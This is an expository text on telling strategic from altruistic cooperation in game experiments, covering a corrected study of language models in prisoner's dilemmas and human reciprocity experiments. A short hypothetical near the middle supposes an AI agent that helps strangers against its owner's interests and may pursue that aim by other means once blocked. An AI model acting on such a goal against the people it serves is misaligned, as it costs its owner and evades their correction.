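Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI agent to book loading slots at a port. One morning the agent gives up its slot to a rival firm's agent. Its own truck has to wait, which costs the firm €40, and the log shows nothing in return. To find out why, the analyst can work through this list in order:

| What to recover | Where to look |
|---|---|
| 1. The actions available | Rules, software permissions, default moves |
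| 2. The payoffs | Contracts, scoring code, the agent's instructions |
| 3. The partner, and whether it would reciprocate | Account names, the partner's past moves, the agent's stated beliefs |
| 4. Who could see the choice | Access settings, promises of anonymity |
| 5. What record would survive | Ratings, deletion rules, the agent's own memory |
| 6. The horizon | End dates, announced numbers of rounds, the length of earlier dealings |
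| 7. Earlier promises and grievances | Messages, old contracts, past disputes |

The reconstruction starts with actions and payoffs because they determine whether the choice was dominated. If it wasn't, there may be no sacrifice to explain.

A log usually lists the moves agents made but not the alternatives they had. It may also list moves that nobody made. If the port's software releases any slot that an agent fails to confirm in time, the entry "released" could mean the agent was generous or slow. The instructions may also forbid moves that the software allows. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own earlier study of language models playing games in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. In one bluffing game, the instructions forbade players to claim a number lower than the one they held, but the software accepted such claims. One model made them 3.2%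 of the time.

A game's payoffs can differ between the code, the instructions to the players and the analyst's write-up. The first write-up of the bluffing game gave payoffs that were not in the code. In another game, a message told both players that they would earn a point if one correctly predicted the other's confidence, but the code gave the point only to the predictor. To explain a move, an analyst should start from the instructions and then check whether the player could have learned the real payoffs from its score. The port's booking agent may not have lost anything itself if its designers score it on how many trucks the whole port handles.

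The rival's later behaviour is poor evidence of what the agent expected. If the rival never returned the favour, the agent may have been wrong about it. The rival's moves before that morning are better evidence, if the agent knew about them. An analyst can also ask the agent what it expected, but the answer may not match the belief it acted on. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, note that people who say they believe something may hold that belief with varying confidence. Their behaviour may also depend on an assessment they can't put into words.

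An experimenter's promise of anonymity doesn't prove that the players felt unobserved, either. Delton and colleagues cite experiments in which telling people they were anonymous often didn't make them more selfish, but a procedure that visibly guaranteed anonymity did make them less generous.

An analyst's files may include events the agent couldn't remember. An AI agent that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones can't recall an old favour, even if the logs go back years. The files may also omit things the agent saw. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun reworded the instructions for the bluffing game, the logs of those runs left out the history of earlier rounds. Their analysis software searched for that history, found none and gave a bluffing rate of zero, although the models had bluffed 58% to 67% of the time when they held a low number.

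Analysts can easily get the horizon wrong because they usually know how long the game lasted, while the agent may not have known. Woodward (2008), in *Social Preferences in Experimental Economics*, points out that even the term "one-shot" is ambiguous. It can mean a game that someone plays only once in their life, or one that they play often but always with a new partner. For example, a traveller who tips in a dozen roadside restaurants has experience with tipping but may never see any of the waiters again.

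Finally, the log may begin too late. The rival's agent may have given up a slot last month, under an arrangement the two firms made by phone. Relevant history can also lie outside the game. Woodward describes an experiment among the Orma of Kenya, who could put money into a common pot that the experimenter then increased and shared out equally. They contributed 58% of their money on average. They associated the game with the *harambee*, a village collection for projects such as schools, and one was under way at the time. An analyst could not have learned this from the experimenter's rules alone.

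With these facts, the analyst can calculate whether the choice was worthwhile. Suppose the two booking agents meet every week, a return favour saves €60, and the rival has returned three of the last four favours but never helped an agent that refused it. Giving up the slot then costs €40 and brings an expected €45, even if only the next favour counts. If the agent had no access to that history, the calculation doesn't explain its choice. If the analyst can't find out whether the rival knew who had released the slot, the analyst needs to work out both cases, because a rival that didn't know had no reason to return the favour.

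### A last round that the players did not know about

The correction by Pechon-Elkins and Chun shows how much a mistake about the horizon can matter. In February 2026 they had seven language models play 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs, exchanging messages before each decision. In the first version of the study, they reported that the number of rounds was random, with a maximum of 15 that the players knew. Backward induction predicts defection in every round when the maximum is known, and they compared the models' cooperation with that prediction.

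But the models didn't know when the game would end. Every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompt gave only the number of the current round. The prediction of constant defection doesn't apply to such a game, and the corrected version dropped it. With these payoffs, a player who wants only points should cooperate with a Grim partner even in round 15 if it thinks the chance of another round is always at least 50%.

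The record of moves was also wrong. The study limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. Kimi K2, which reasons at length before answering, often reached the limit without giving an answer, and this accounted for 1,498 of its 1,920 moves. These false defections helped lower the recorded cooperation rate to 76%, a decline that looks like the late collapse expected of players who know that the end is near.

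When Pechon-Elkins and Chun counted only the answers that models actually gave, the late collapse disappeared:

| Rounds | Cooperation among valid answers |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.5% |
| 9–10 | 89.4% |
| 11–15 | 89.5% |

The first version credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing" because the model beat all the others by defecting while they cooperated. The correction withdrew this description too. Most of those defections were not choices, so they are not evidence of Kimi K2's goals or skill.

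In the bluffing game, two mistakes made the models seem to converge on equilibrium play. The first version of the study calculated that models holding a low number should bluff 34% of the time in equilibrium, but the correct rate for the game they played is two-thirds. The software also replaced empty answers with a fixed move that was never a bluff, which lowered the recorded rate. That rate drifted towards 34%, so the study reported convergence. Among valid answers, the models bluffed about 52% of the time in the last two rounds, which is not close to either 34% or two-thirds.

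The correction removes a reason to think that the models were acting against their own incentives, but it doesn't show why they cooperated. Players might cooperate about 90% of the time because they expected more rounds, cared about their partners or cooperated out of habit. It would help to know how long the models expected the game to last. An experimenter could ask a separate copy of each model at the same point in the game, since asking the player itself might make it think about the end.

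The average also includes moves against Kimi K2, whose partners faced many defections that no model had chosen. One calculation in the corrected version still relies on the number of rounds remaining, which the players did not know. Pechon-Elkins and Chun included this number in the formula they used to score each move and measure how closely the models followed their incentives. The estimates for the prisoner's dilemma were almost exactly zero for every model they could assess. They warn against treating these estimates as a measure of rationality, and the formula's reliance on a number the players did not know is another reason not to.

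### Acting on a small chance of meeting again

The language models had no information about the horizon, but people in experiments usually have some. Many still cooperate after hearing that they will never meet their partner again. They may be acting on the small chance that they will.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, give the example of a tired traveller who refuses to share a cab at the airport with a stranger. At a job interview the next day, the traveller finds that the stranger heads the department. It was reasonable to think they wouldn't meet again, but sharing the cab would have been an easy precaution.

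Suppose a favour costs 1 and, if the two people do meet again, it starts a relationship worth 10. If q is the chance of meeting again, doing the favour is worthwhile when 10q > 1, or q > 0.1. Someone who is 85% sure of never seeing the stranger again should therefore help. (If the 10 is what remains after paying for the favour, the condition is 10q > 1 − q, and the threshold falls to one in eleven.)

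Delton and colleagues tested this reasoning in simulations of an evolving population. Each generation had 500 agents, paired at random. Some pairs played a one-round prisoner's dilemma, and others played a repeated one with continuation probability δ. In every round, an agent could give its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself. Before playing, each agent received a sometimes misleading clue about which kind of game it was in, then chose between tit for tat and constant defection. Agents that earned more had more offspring, and the process ran for 10,000 generations.

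Cooperating in the first round costs c in either kind of game. If the game is repeated and the partner also plays tit for tat, it secures an expected δ/(1 − δ) later rounds of joint cooperation, each worth b − c. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

q × (b − c) × δ/(1 − δ) > c,

where q is the chance that the game is repeated, given the clue. With b = 3 and c = 1, the thresholds are:

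| Average length of a repeated game | Lowest q at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 50% |
| 5 rounds | 12.5% |
| 10 rounds | 5.6% |
| 20 rounds | 2.6% |
| 100 rounds | 0.5% |

In the first set of simulations, agents worked out the odds correctly from the clue, and their willingness to cooperate when a single game was more likely could evolve. At first they almost never cooperated in that case. In one version, half the pairs played a single game, and agents that judged a single game more likely were wrong 16% of the time. These agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged 5 rounds, and 96% when they averaged 10. Even when clearer clues reduced the chance of being wrong to 7%, agents cooperated 47% of the time if repeated games averaged 10 rounds.

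The formula helps explain these results. With 5 rounds, the threshold is 12.5% if the partner is sure to cooperate in a repeated game. At first, some partners misread their own clue and defect, which raises the threshold to about 15%. That is still just below 16%, so cooperation spreads, and as it does, the threshold falls back towards 12.5%.

In the second set, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing a game was repeated could evolve. They evolved to need very little. With the same odds and benefits as in the first example, they cooperated in about 60% of single games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

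Agents in the two sets behave similarly for different reasons. Those in the first set judge the odds correctly and cooperate anyway, while those in the second wrongly believe that they will meet their partner again. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to measure their beliefs with more than a yes-or-no question. An agent in the first set would answer that it didn't expect to meet its partner again, and the analyst might then call it an altruist, overlooking the 16% chance of another meeting that makes cooperation worthwhile.

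The same uncertainty can affect behaviour in an announced last round. In a reply to critics, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) extend their argument to last moves and to games of definite expected length, because people can't be certain about those either. This weakens the last-round test of motives, since a player who cooperates after being told the game is ending may care about the partner, or may think the two could still meet outside the laboratory.

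### Fairness towards strangers

Other researchers think that people simply care about fairness, even towards strangers. In *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, Fehr and Henrich (2003) describe "strong reciprocity", in which people repay gifts and punish unfairness in anonymous, one-off encounters with non-relatives. They argue that theories based on kinship, repeated dealings, signalling or reputation can explain this only as a maladaptation, meaning behaviour that harms the people who engage in it. They say the evidence suggests that it is adaptive, so a different evolutionary explanation is needed.

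In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. When the game is played only once, a second player who wants only money should accept any positive amount. But in most of the developed countries studied, according to Woodward, people reject offers below 20% of the total about half the time. In games with a common pot, some players also pay to punish those who contribute little, even in the final round, when punishment can't improve anyone's later behaviour.

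Binmore and fellow economist Larry Samuelson attribute such behaviour to confusion or to habits from repeated games, which in their view make up almost all of real social life. A habit of rejecting low offers protects a person's reputation in ordinary life, and the same person may reject a stranger's low offer without considering whether doing so will help.

In reply, Colin Camerer, Ernst Fehr and Herbert Gintis point out that people do distinguish between the two situations. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had people play ten ultimatum games, each with a new partner. Proposers knew how the responder had behaved before in one version but not in the other. When proposers knew, the great majority of responders demanded more. They evidently understood that a reputation for toughness would get them better offers.

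This counts against the idea that people treat every encounter as a repeated one, but not against the simulations by Delton and colleagues. Their agents also cooperate less when the evidence points to a single encounter, but still more than a simple theory would predict. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would need to know how strongly each player believed that the encounter was isolated, and whether those who were nearly certain were still generous.

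Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, defends another view, which he calls the norm-psychology hypothesis. He argues that people evolved to learn the rules of their own society. The folk theorem shows that repeated dealings can sustain many different patterns of behaviour, so a newcomer does better to copy the local pattern than to cooperate automatically.

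Experiments in small-scale societies fit this view well. Woodward reports that among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose economic life centres on the individual family, the average ultimatum offer was 26% and almost nobody rejected an offer. Among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, offers above half were common, and people often rejected even those. People there commonly refuse gifts to avoid being under an obligation.

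Zefferman also challenged Delton's simulations, in which agents had only two strategies, so one that defected in the first round had to go on defecting. Zefferman added others, including tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and "hesitant Grim", which defects once, cooperates in the second round and then punishes any defection permanently. A player who defects once against tit for two tats gains without being punished. Tit for tat does worse than tit for two tats against hesitant Grim, because it retaliates in the second round and triggers the permanent punishment.

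Zefferman then considered agents with no information about whether a game was single or repeated, which should most favor cooperating with strangers. He checked 250 combinations of benefits, game lengths and shares of single games. With the two original strategies, first-round cooperation was stable in most combinations. It was stable in 160 when he replaced constant defection with a strategy that defects once and then makes amends, and in none when the population included tit for two tats and hesitant Grim.

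Delton and Krasnow reply that their model predicts this. In Zefferman's last case, even an agent that is certain of a long relationship does best to defect in the first round. An agent therefore loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter, and has no reason to be generous as a precaution. They say they never claimed that generosity would always evolve. They assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked what uncertainty would add to it.

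The reply is logically sound, but it narrows the claim. Uncertainty produces generosity towards strangers only if a selfish first move would do lasting damage to a long relationship. Whether that was true for early humans depends on how forgiving they were, and neither simulation can show that. The theory can also fit too many results. Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, call its most general form "exceedingly flexible". Before using the theory to explain a particular favour, an analyst should estimate the chance of a second meeting and how much the person stood to lose by refusing.

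The hard question for the norm-psychology view is why so many societies have generous norms when repeated play can support selfish ones equally well. Zefferman answers that groups with more cooperative norms tend to outcompete others. Delton and Krasnow think this extra process is not needed to explain generosity in single encounters.

### Whether a habit is a goal

If people bring habits from repeated games into one-shot games, it isn't obvious whether those habits are mistakes or part of what they want. Woodward says that a preference must produce choices that are consistent with one another and must be reasonably stable across different situations. A habit of helping could meet both conditions even if it came from repeated games.

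A motive's origin is separate from its current aim. Delton and colleagues suggest that generosity evolved because it benefited the giver, but that people may have evolved to feel generous even when they see no possible gain. In the terms used here, someone with such a feeling has an other-regarding preference and isn't calculating the value of a second meeting, even though repeated play explains why they have that preference.

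Other habits have no such aim. Suppose a person always presses the left button in a prisoner's dilemma because it has meant "cooperate" in every earlier game. The experimenter then announces that the left button will take points from the partner. Someone who cares about the partner will switch buttons, while someone acting purely from habit may keep pressing the left one. If the experimenter removes the button, the person who cares about the partner will look for another way to help.

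There is only weak evidence that people's behaviour in the laboratory meets Woodward's conditions. He finds little sign that a person who punishes unfairness in one game will do so in another, and choices change unpredictably with the wording, the degree of anonymity and the options on offer. Cooperation also declines when people play a series of one-shot games with different partners. They may be learning that their habit of cooperating doesn't suit the laboratory, or they may be willing to cooperate only while others do. Woodward thinks a substantial share of people are such conditional cooperators, and that experiments may often measure social norms rather than personal preferences.

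He also describes a dilemma in using single games to learn why people cooperate in ordinary life. If players bring their everyday habits into the laboratory, their cooperation there may come from the same self-interest that sustains it outside. If they don't, their behaviour in the laboratory may say little about their motives elsewhere. He finds evidence from repeated games more convincing, such as the finding that contributions to a common pot rise when cooperators can form groups with one another.

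The difference between a habit and a goal also affects what a developer should do about an AI agent that learned to cooperate in long games and now helps strangers even when this harms its owner. If the agent is repeating a move that used to earn rewards, training it on single encounters might be enough to correct it. If it has come to value its partners' success, it may find other ways to help them once that move stops working, and the developer would have to change the goal.

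## Experiments that remove or vary the future

Experimenters can control what players expect, which an analyst studying an old record has to guess. They can end a relationship after one round, announce which round is the last, or hide a player's record from later partners. People who cooperate for instrumental reasons should then cooperate less, while people who care about their partners should keep cooperating.

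### Partners and strangers

In the simplest design, some people play every round with the same partner and others face someone new each time. Both groups play the same stage game for the same number of rounds, but only those with a fixed partner can reciprocate directly.

*Revisiting Strategic versus Non-strategic Cooperation* (Reuben and Suetens, 2009) lists experiments, including prisoner's dilemmas, trust games and games with a common pot, in which fixed partners cooperated more than strangers did. It also cites an exception, a 1988 common-pot experiment in which Andreoni found more cooperation among strangers. Andreoni and Rachel Croson later tried to explain the mixed results.

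Even when partners do cooperate more, their reason may not be strategic. Someone who always repays kindness, whether or not there is a next round, will cooperate more with a fixed partner if they expect that partner to cooperate more.

Even when the experimenter reshuffles a small group every round, a selfish player might cooperate because defecting could hurt them in later rounds. If the player defects against Ann, she might be annoyed and defect against Ben, who might then defect against the player when they meet.

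*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) removed this possibility. The experiment split 40 people into two groups of 20, and each person met every member of the other group exactly once. The matches were ordered so that nobody a player had already met could influence anyone the player had yet to meet, and everyone saw the timetable. Joint cooperation earned each player 800 points, joint defection 350, defecting alone 1,000 and cooperating alone nothing. The points were chances in a lottery, so 800 points gave an 80% chance of winning a dollar. Players therefore did best by maximising their average points, whatever their attitude to risk.

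People cooperated 38% of the time in their first ten encounters and 22% in their last ten. Another 30 people played ten single encounters for practice and then two ten-round games, each with a fixed partner. They cooperated 52% of the time in the first game and 57% in the second. Among people with similar experience, the prospect of more rounds with the same partner more than doubled cooperation, but some people cooperated without it.

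To explain the remaining 22%, Cooper and colleagues assumed that altruists mean to cooperate, egoists mean to defect, and both sometimes make mistakes. They classed anyone who cooperated in more than half of the last ten encounters as an altruist. Only five of the 40 people (12.5%) qualified, and one of those five cooperated every time. Another 34 were classed as egoists, of whom 14 always defected, and one person was evenly split. The individual rates imply that people classed as egoists made more than half of the cooperative choices, and under the model's assumptions those choices were mistakes.

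### Why neither reputation nor altruism was enough

In the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, selfish players cooperate early in a game of known length because their partner might be the kind who responds to cooperation. The model can't explain cooperation between strangers who will never meet again. It also fits the ten-round games poorly. In the version Cooper and colleagues tested, cooperation should start at almost 70% and fall below 10% by round five. Instead, it stayed above 50% through round nine, and 14 of the 60 choices in the last round were cooperative. Only three of the 30 pairs played entirely as the model requires.

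Andreoni and Miller had reached a more favourable conclusion about the model, but Cooper and colleagues object that this conclusion relied on average cooperation, which can decline roughly as the model predicts even if hardly any individual follows the predicted strategy. Andreoni and Miller's experiment did include a useful test of beliefs. According to Duffy and colleagues, players knew the probability that their partner was a computer playing tit for tat, and they cooperated more when it was higher.

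Altruism alone doesn't explain the ten-round games either. If egoists always defected, only pairs of altruists would keep cooperating after round one. A cooperation rate above 50% would then require more than 70% of players to be altruists, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about one-half. But with that many altruists, egoists would do better to imitate them. An egoist who cooperates in round one loses 350 points if the partner defects. If the partner is an altruist, cooperating can secure up to nine rounds, each worth 450 points more than joint defection. Imitation is worthwhile once altruists make up about 8% of players, because 0.08 × 9 × 450 is roughly 0.92 × 350.

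The estimate of 12.5% from the single encounters is above that threshold, so a small number of altruists could give everyone else a reason to build a reputation. Cooper and colleagues found that a model with both motives fitted about 30% of pairs, which was better than reputation alone, but it still got the timing of the decline wrong. They compared play with only a few of the many possible equilibria, and their estimate of altruism comes from one group of 40 people. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding that neither motive alone was enough.

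### Random and announced endings

In his 2005 experiments on the shadow of the future, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a known length, keeping the expected number of rounds the same. Theory predicts more cooperation with the random ending, because backward induction applies only when the length is known. If people simply liked to cooperate with someone they would see several times, the ending rule shouldn't matter. Dal Bó's results followed the theory closely.

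Some of Dal Bó's subjects seem to have understood the difference between a fixed and a random end. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) points out that economics students in his experiments cooperated less than other students in single encounters and games of known length, but more in games with a random end. If they were just less kind, they should have cooperated less in all three.

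However, a comparison between groups can't show which individuals were strategic. A random ending also changes what players expect from one another, so a person who only wants to match their partner's behaviour may cooperate more too.

People seem to need practice before they respond to the chance of another round. Duffy and colleagues used estimates from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of repeated-game experiments to calculate how often people would cooperate with one another at two continuation probabilities:

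| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **New players** | 45.5% | 56% |
| **After 25 repeated games** | 16.1% | 62.7% |

A beginner's cooperation is weak evidence of motive, because beginners cooperate almost as often when the game will probably end after one round as when it will probably continue. As they gain experience, they cooperate much less in games where cooperating can't earn them more, and slightly more in games where it can. When the chance of another round is only 10% (δ = 0.1), some of the early cooperation may come from people who don't yet understand the game, and some from people who want to be kind but stop after their partners defect.

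### The same person with and without a next round

Reuben and Suetens compared each person's choices with and without future rounds. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and the game continued with probability δ after each round. Before learning whether the current round was the last, the second mover chose how to respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the game continued and if it ended. The computer then carried out the choice that applied.

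The second movers' answers don't depend on guesses about the partner. A second mover who repays cooperation only if the game continues is cooperating strategically, while one who also repays it in the last round must have at least one other reason.

The experiments included 312 people. The main results come from 96 second movers in three groups, one of economics students at Tilburg University and two of students of other subjects at Northwestern University. Joint defection always earned each player 15 points, and defecting against a cooperator earned 33. The reward for joint cooperation varied, but δ was always below the grim-trigger threshold, so two players who each knew the other was selfish could not have sustained cooperation.

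Across the groups, 27% to 33% of second movers repaid cooperation only when the game would continue. Another 6% to 23% repaid it in the last round as well, 28% to 60% always defected, and fewer than 5% always cooperated. The rest gave less common combinations of answers.

The design also helps explain why cooperation collapses at the end of a game. Second movers may stop cooperating because they have nothing left to gain, or first movers may stop because they expect this. Reuben and Suetens separated the two causes by combining one player's answers for a continuing round with the other's answers for a last round:

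| | Tilburg | Northwestern, low reward | Northwestern, high reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points each for joint cooperation | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| δ, with the grim-trigger threshold in brackets | 0.6 (0.61) | 0.5 (0.72) | 0.5 (0.56) |
| Joint cooperation, both answering for a continuing round | 33% | 10% | 25% |
| Only the second mover answering for a last round | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| Only the first mover answering for a last round | 13% | 10% | 15% |
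| Both answering for a last round | 4% | 0% | 10% |

In the low-reward group, the second movers' change of plan caused almost all of the collapse. In the high-reward group, the first movers' distrust mattered more. Many second movers there would have repaid cooperation in the last round, but the first movers didn't give them the chance. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that these second movers were selfish.

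The strategic second movers may have had good reason to cooperate even though δ was below the threshold, because a first mover who would cooperate even in the last round gives a selfish partner a chance to exploit them then. Suppose a first mover in the low-reward group will punish any defection for good. A second mover who cooperates in a continuing round gives up 33 − 20 = 13 points. In return, they can expect one more continuing round on average, worth 5 points more than joint defection. They also have a chance q of gaining 18 points by exploiting the first mover in the last round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if 5 + 18q > 13, or q > 44%.

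The same calculation gives a threshold of 11% in the high-reward group and 3% at Tilburg. The first movers' reported strategies imply that, of those who cooperated in a continuing round, about 43%, 31% and 19%, respectively, also cooperated in a last round. So strategic cooperation was probably profitable in two groups and close to breaking even in the low-reward group. Its profitability depended on some first movers having other motives or making mistakes, and the second movers couldn't have known these percentages.

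Asking about both cases together might have encouraged people to treat them differently. Reuben and Suetens checked this with two control groups, in which players knew before choosing whether the game would continue. They found no significant difference, but each control group had only 30 players who moved second, so they could have missed a moderate one. The results also don't show why some people always defected. Those players might have had no interest in the future, or understood it and expected no cooperation.

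People were more willing to repay cooperation in the last round when the reward was high. They may care about their partners but be less willing to help when they must give up more, since repaying meant giving up 10 points in the high-reward group and 13 in the low-reward one. Reuben and Suetens note that mistakes could produce the same pattern, because people may be more likely to make a mistake when they lose fewer points by it.

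### Hiding the record

The same kind of comparison can test for indirect reciprocity. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's helping game, future donors may see a score based on a donor's last five decisions. The experiment had five sessions of 80 rounds, with 16 people in each session. Each person's score was visible for either the first 40 rounds or the last 40, and everyone knew this from the start. All scores went back to zero at the halfway point, so nobody could build a reputation in advance.

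Donors helped at these rates, leaving out recipients whose records were still incomplete:

| | Donor's score visible | Donor's score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient's score visible** | 74% | 37% |
| **Recipient's score hidden** | 69% | 32% |

Hiding the recipient's score made much less difference on average than hiding the donor's.

Many people managed their reputations quite precisely. The most common visible score was four acts of help out of five, while the most common hidden score was zero. Four out of five was also the most profitable visible score to maintain. It earned an average of 2.4 points a round, against 1.9 for a perfect record, because an occasional refusal saved the 6-point cost of helping and did little harm.

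Each person played under both conditions, so Engelmann and Fischbacher could also compare individuals. Of the 80 people, 64 helped clearly more often when their score was visible, and the other 16 showed no clear strategic response. Of the 64, 20 never helped when their score was hidden. Twelve of those 20 ignored the recipient's record, so they took part in indirect reciprocity without helping to enforce it.

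Since 32% of donors helped when neither score was visible, Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that altruism or a wish to increase the total payoff also matters. But with only 16 people in a session, some donors might have hoped that helping would encourage others to keep helping, as in the chain from Ann to Ben, so the 32% isn't a pure measure of either motive. The individual categories also depend on the researchers' own cut-offs and, in some cases, on few decisions. The effect of visibility is more reliable because it appeared in all five sessions.

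### Whether generous people cooperate more

An experimenter can also measure people's generosity separately, without varying the future, and test whether it predicts their cooperation. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with another who has no say. When the game is anonymous and played only once, giving money away always leaves the divider with less than keeping it all, so giving may reveal concern for the recipient.

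Dreber and colleagues combined this game with a repeated prisoner's dilemma for 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area. After each round, another followed with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed one in eight moves at random. Constant defection was the only equilibrium when the partner received 3 units, but the larger benefits allowed equilibria with some cooperation. Afterwards, each person could share $6 with a stranger whom the researchers would recruit later. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

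At the lowest benefit, people who gave money cooperated more than those who gave nothing, by an estimated 16 percentage points. At the higher benefits, the estimated difference was only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. People who gave nothing were also more likely to defect constantly at the lowest benefit, but if anything less likely at the higher ones.

If the future makes cooperation profitable, even a selfish person has a reason to cooperate, so generosity can't add much to cooperation. When cooperation isn't profitable, generous people are more likely to keep cooperating. In a questionnaire, a large majority of respondents also rated earning the most points in the long run as a stronger reason for cooperating than helping the partner, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone.

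The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the two estimates suggest. Only 72 people, in three sessions, played with the lowest benefit. The difference between the two relationships was statistically significant only when Dreber and colleagues controlled for personal characteristics such as age and gender. The dictator game also came last, so earlier play could have affected the gifts, though controlling for people's earnings did not change the main result.

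A gift to a stranger may also be a poor measure of concern for a cooperative partner, who, unlike the stranger, has done something to deserve it. In Reuben and Suetens's experiment, hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally, but up to 23% of second movers repaid cooperation in a last round. People who repay cooperation might still give a stranger nothing.

### A partner with no interests and no secrets

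Someone who cooperates with a stranger in a final round may have misunderstood the game. Duffy and colleagues looked for mistakes by replacing the human partner with a computer that followed the Grim strategy, so nobody received the partner's points. Subjects had to pass a quiz on the computer's rules before playing 24 repeated games against it. The screen showed the computer's next move before each choice, so subjects didn't have to guess what it would do.

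The best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and defect throughout if it was below. Two samples faced mostly short games, with δ between 0.1 and 0.7. A third faced longer ones, with δ up to 0.85. Very few people followed the best plan in every round, and most made a mistake that is hard to justify:

| | Students, short games | Online workers, short games | Students, longer games |
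|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 149 | 101 |
| Always chose the best move | 2% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game | 52% | 54% | about 60% |

Even someone who chose correctly 95% of the time would have only about a 9% chance of getting all 48 decisions right in the short games. But in the second half of the experiment, the students in the short games made the best choice only 66% of the time and the online workers 62%, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin.

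Cooperating after defecting is the clearest error, because Grim defects in every round after a player's first defection. Against a person, the same move could be an apology, an attempt to restart cooperation or an act of kindness, but it can't achieve any of those things against this computer. A few people may have been checking that the computer followed its rule, but about a quarter of the students and 30% of the online workers made the error in at least three of the 13 short games that went beyond one round.

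Other mistakes looked like generosity or selfishness. At δ = 0.4, where defection was best, more than half of the people in both short-game samples cooperated in the first round. At δ = 0.7, where cooperation was best, about a quarter defected. In the longer games, 86% of people could have earned more by cooperating in every round of every game, including those where defection was best.

The mistakes weren't random, because people still cooperated more when the future mattered more. Students' first-round cooperation in the short games rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, and online workers' rose from 25.5% to 74%. People with higher scores on a test of careful reasoning responded more strongly to δ and were less likely to cooperate after defecting. Among people with lower scores, those who described themselves as patient tended to cooperate more. Duffy and colleagues suggest that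 people who find the game hard to understand rely on how they usually behave outside the laboratory.

Practice reduced how often people cooperated after defecting, but it also made them more likely to defect late, hoping that the round would be the last. A player who defects late against a human partner looks like someone who no longer feels goodwill toward that partner.

The experiment shows that people make these mistakes even when their partner is fully predictable. Duffy and colleagues doubt that people would make fewer mistakes with human partners, who are harder to understand. That is plausible, though people may take a human partner more seriously. The result doesn't show that all cooperation in single encounters is a mistake, because participants had no human partner to be kind to.

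### How the motives mix

The studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be combined into one estimate of how many people are of each type. Still, instrumental motives were usually the most common reason for cooperating when the players would interact again. Most of the second movers at Tilburg and Northwestern who repaid cooperation did so for instrumental reasons, and about half of the help given by donors with visible scores was instrumental. A smaller group cooperated even when they had nothing to gain.

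Many people also had more than one motive. In the helping game, 44 of the 80 people helped at least sometimes when their score was hidden, but more often when it was visible. Anyone who classed them as purely altruists or purely strategists would predict their behaviour badly in one of the two conditions. Even a few altruists can also change how selfish people behave, by making it profitable to build a reputation.

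Mistakes can lead experimenters to overcount altruists in single encounters and defectors in long relationships. A selfish person who cooperates by mistake in a single encounter looks generous. In a long relationship where cooperation is in a person's interest, someone who defects by mistake looks greedy or impatient.

The robot experiment gives a rough idea of the possible error. At δ = 0.1, the students cooperated with the robot by mistake 9.5% of the time. Suppose selfish people in Cooper and colleagues' single encounters made mistakes at the same rate, and altruists always cooperated. About 14% of people would then have to be altruists to produce the observed cooperation rate of 22%. With the online workers' mistake rate of 25.5%, mistakes alone would more than account for it. The payoffs and subjects differed, so neither calculation gives a real estimate of altruism. To get one, an experimenter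 would need the same people to play against both a person and a robot.

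## Inferring strategies from records of play

Sometimes an analyst cannot rerun a game and has only a log of the moves. The analyst can still use the log to identify which rule a player seems to have followed, which narrows down the possible motives. For example, a player who cooperates only to keep a partner cooperating should stop once that partner has clearly stopped cooperating for good.

### Cooperation after each outcome

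The simplest method is to sort the rounds by what happened in the round before, and count how often the player cooperated next. Here is an invented record of twelve rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player** | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **Partner** | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |

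The player cooperated in ten of the twelve rounds. The next table compares its responses with tit for tat and with win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the player's last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

| Last round (player, partner) | Player then cooperated | Tit for tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 7 times out of 7 | C | C |
| C, D | 0 out of 2 | D | D |
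| D, C | 1 out of 1 | C | D |
| D, D | 1 out of 1 | D | C |

Each rule mispredicts one move. Tit for tat wrongly predicts defection in round 9, and win-stay, lose-shift wrongly predicts it in round 5. The other rounds don't distinguish the two rules, because both predict the same move after joint cooperation and after a lone defection by the partner.

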